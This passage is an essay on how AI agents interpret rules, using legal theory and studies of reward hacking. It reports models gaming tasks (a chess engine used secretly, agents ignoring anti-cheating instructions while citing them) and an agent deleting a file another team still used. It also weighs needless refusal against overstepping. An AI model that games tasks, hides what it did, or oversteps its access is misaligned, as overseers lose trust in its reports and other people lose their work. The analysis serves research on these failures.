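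Llama exploited the word because the researchers had given it a goal that conflicted with the user's. Textualism assumes a reader with no stake in the result, but an AI agent often has a target to meet. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest designing systems that take what H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, accepting the law as a standard for their own conduct rather than merely avoiding penalties. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that such an agent might respect a law's spirit as well as its letter. This proposal describes the kind of system developers would like to build more than how to build it.

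Sometimes the wording of an instruction is partly to blame. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra learned that it was being tested on "your ability to play chess". It used a chess engine in all 20 games. When Hoang changed "your ability" to "your own reasoning", it used one in only 1 of 10. Hoang argues that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one. The distinction is fair, but Astra never mentioned the engine in its final answers, which makes an innocent misreading less likely. Brendan Long, a commenter, objected that users need to know beforehand that a system will do what they intend. Hoang found the new wording by trying 41 versions of the prompt, which nobody can do for a case they haven't foreseen.

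Newer models differ widely in how often they game their tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports tests by the safety firm Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8 percent of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8 percent. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Just over five months earlier, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The two organisations used different tests, so their figures do not measure OpenAI's progress. But Astra's low rate suggests that giving a model written goals does not inevitably lead to gaming.

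Better interpretation would not prevent all reward hacking, because some agents read a rule correctly and disobey it. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to those instructions in their reasoning.

### When the system's judgment replaces the rule

An assistant that follows purpose can go wrong in the opposite way, by interpreting a company's rule so that it no longer limits what the assistant does. It might decide that the company bans impersonation to make people feel at ease, and then imitate a lonely man's late wife without telling him that it is a machine.

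Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges, since both extend patterns from past material to new cases. He warns that developers who only tell a model to be "helpful" or "fair" leave it to interpret those words. He draws his remedies from two legal theorists. Ronald Dworkin thought judges should choose the reading that fits past decisions and shows them in their best moral light. Caputo infers that developers should rank their principles and say which prevails in a conflict. Cass Sunstein pointed out that people can often agree on the right result in a case while disagreeing about the reason. So Caputo would also have members of the public decide a varied set of borderline cases, which the model would treat much as a court treats precedents.

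For the voice assistant, the public might consider a patient who types every word, one who types three words and lets the assistant complete the sentence, and a family that wants a dead man's voice at his funeral. The public's decisions would give the assistant more guidance than the word "impersonate" does. But any new case will be like each of these in some ways and unlike it in others, and Caputo accepts that a model needs some principle for deciding which similarities and differences matter. He also says it is unclear how developers should use current methods to give a model a ranking of principles. Precedents help most with cases close to those already decided, so they would help more with the cloned voice than with the implant.

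### Whether following the spirit collapses into following values

In 2025 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that developers build AI agents to refuse illegal acts even when those acts would benefit the people they work for. They argued that law is a more objective and democratic standard than "human values", which people dispute. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, replied that they had not said whether such an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may find the closest alternative that the wording does not forbid, while one that follows the spirit must work out the law's purpose. In her view, this second task "collapses back into value alignment" and so brings back the disputes that O'Keefe and colleagues hoped to avoid.

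She is largely right about what such an agent must understand. Nobody could work out why a town bans vehicles from its park without knowing that people dislike noise and injuries. But a reader can recognise a value without sharing it. A judge who thinks tariffs are foolish can still see that a particular tariff is meant to protect local growers, and apply it accordingly. Similarly, the assistant can work out that the company wants to protect listeners without deciding for itself how much protection they deserve.

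If her claim were fully correct, readers with the same evidence of a rule's purpose would still disagree about its spirit as much as they disagree about what is good. No experiment has tested this directly. The Irish study of the king's speed limit gives her some support, since the students gave a rule's purpose much less weight when they thought that purpose was wicked. But Hannikainen found that legal experts were readier than laypeople to set their moral views aside, which suggests that training can limit the effect. It is unclear whether developers can train a model to do the same.

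The collapse therefore seems partial. An agent that looks for a lawmaker's purpose has fewer choices to make than one told simply to do good, but it must fall back on values when purposes conflict or when it decides how broadly to state them. In the implant case, it must use values to choose between control and speed. O'Keefe and colleagues can still say that a statute's purposes come from an elected legislature, an advantage that a company's own rules lack. None of this affects Hernandez Delgado's other main objection, that nobody has shown it is technically easier to make an agent reliably follow the law than to make it follow values.

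### Whom caution protects

A court that applies lenity knows it is protecting the defendant, so it reads the prohibition narrowly. If the assistant read its own prohibition narrowly, it would use the cloned voice. A developer who wants caution usually wants the system to take a narrow view of what it may do, which protects the people who receive calls but leaves the patient worse off. The developer has to decide whose interests come first, and may need a different answer for each rule.

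*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) lists principles for a model, including a cautious policy for uncertain cases. If the model is unsure whether something counts as gaming, it should assume that it does, and if it cannot comply with the principles, it should stop and say so. This makes sense for a programming task that may be impossible, because the user loses a little time and gets an honest report. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that letting a model bail out of a task substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. But if the assistant stops whenever it is unsure, the patient may lose a conversation that she cannot have any other way.

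Asking is often better than stopping. Kolt and colleagues note that the law of agency, which governs people who act on another's behalf, sometimes obliges an agent to seek clarification. An AI system can ask in seconds while its user is present. But if it asks about every small doubt, people will start approving its requests without reading them. The user may also be the wrong person to ask, for example if the user is a thief who has the patient's recordings.

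### One reader, millions of cases

Suppose a thousand patients make the same unforeseen request, and any judge or model has a 5 percent chance of misjudging it. A thousand judges deciding separately would make about 50 mistakes, while a single model that always gives the same answer would make either none or a thousand. The average is the same, but the judges' disagreement would show that the request needed attention. The Supreme Court often takes a case because lower courts have divided over it. If the model were wrong every time, there would be no disagreement to alert anyone. Once someone noticed the error, though, the developer could correct all the model's later answers together.

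An AI assistant's mistakes may go unnoticed for a long time because no appeal court reviews its decisions. The losing party in a lawsuit can challenge a written judgment, which rests on facts that both sides had a chance to dispute. The assistant relies mostly on the caller's account of the facts. A listener it misleads may never find out, and a patient it refuses may give up. Kolt and colleagues propose that regulators require AI systems to justify high-stakes decisions. This would help if someone checked the reasons, but the developer would also have to look for affected people who never complained.

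Lawmakers also rely on people to break some rules sensibly. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never exceeds the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. A human driver might speed to the hospital, and a police officer might let her go, as Fuller's officer could have left the dozing passenger alone. If the car cannot speed, the officer has no chance to be lenient, so the car's designers have to build in any exception beforehand.

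Keeping to the limit could let the passenger die, so restraint is not always safer. A cautious system has to compare the harm of wrongly acting with the harm of wrongly holding back, and consider which someone could later undo. It can also look for a smaller step before refusing. For example, the assistant could use the stock voice with the bank, and use the cloned voice with the sister after telling her that a machine is reading the patient's words.
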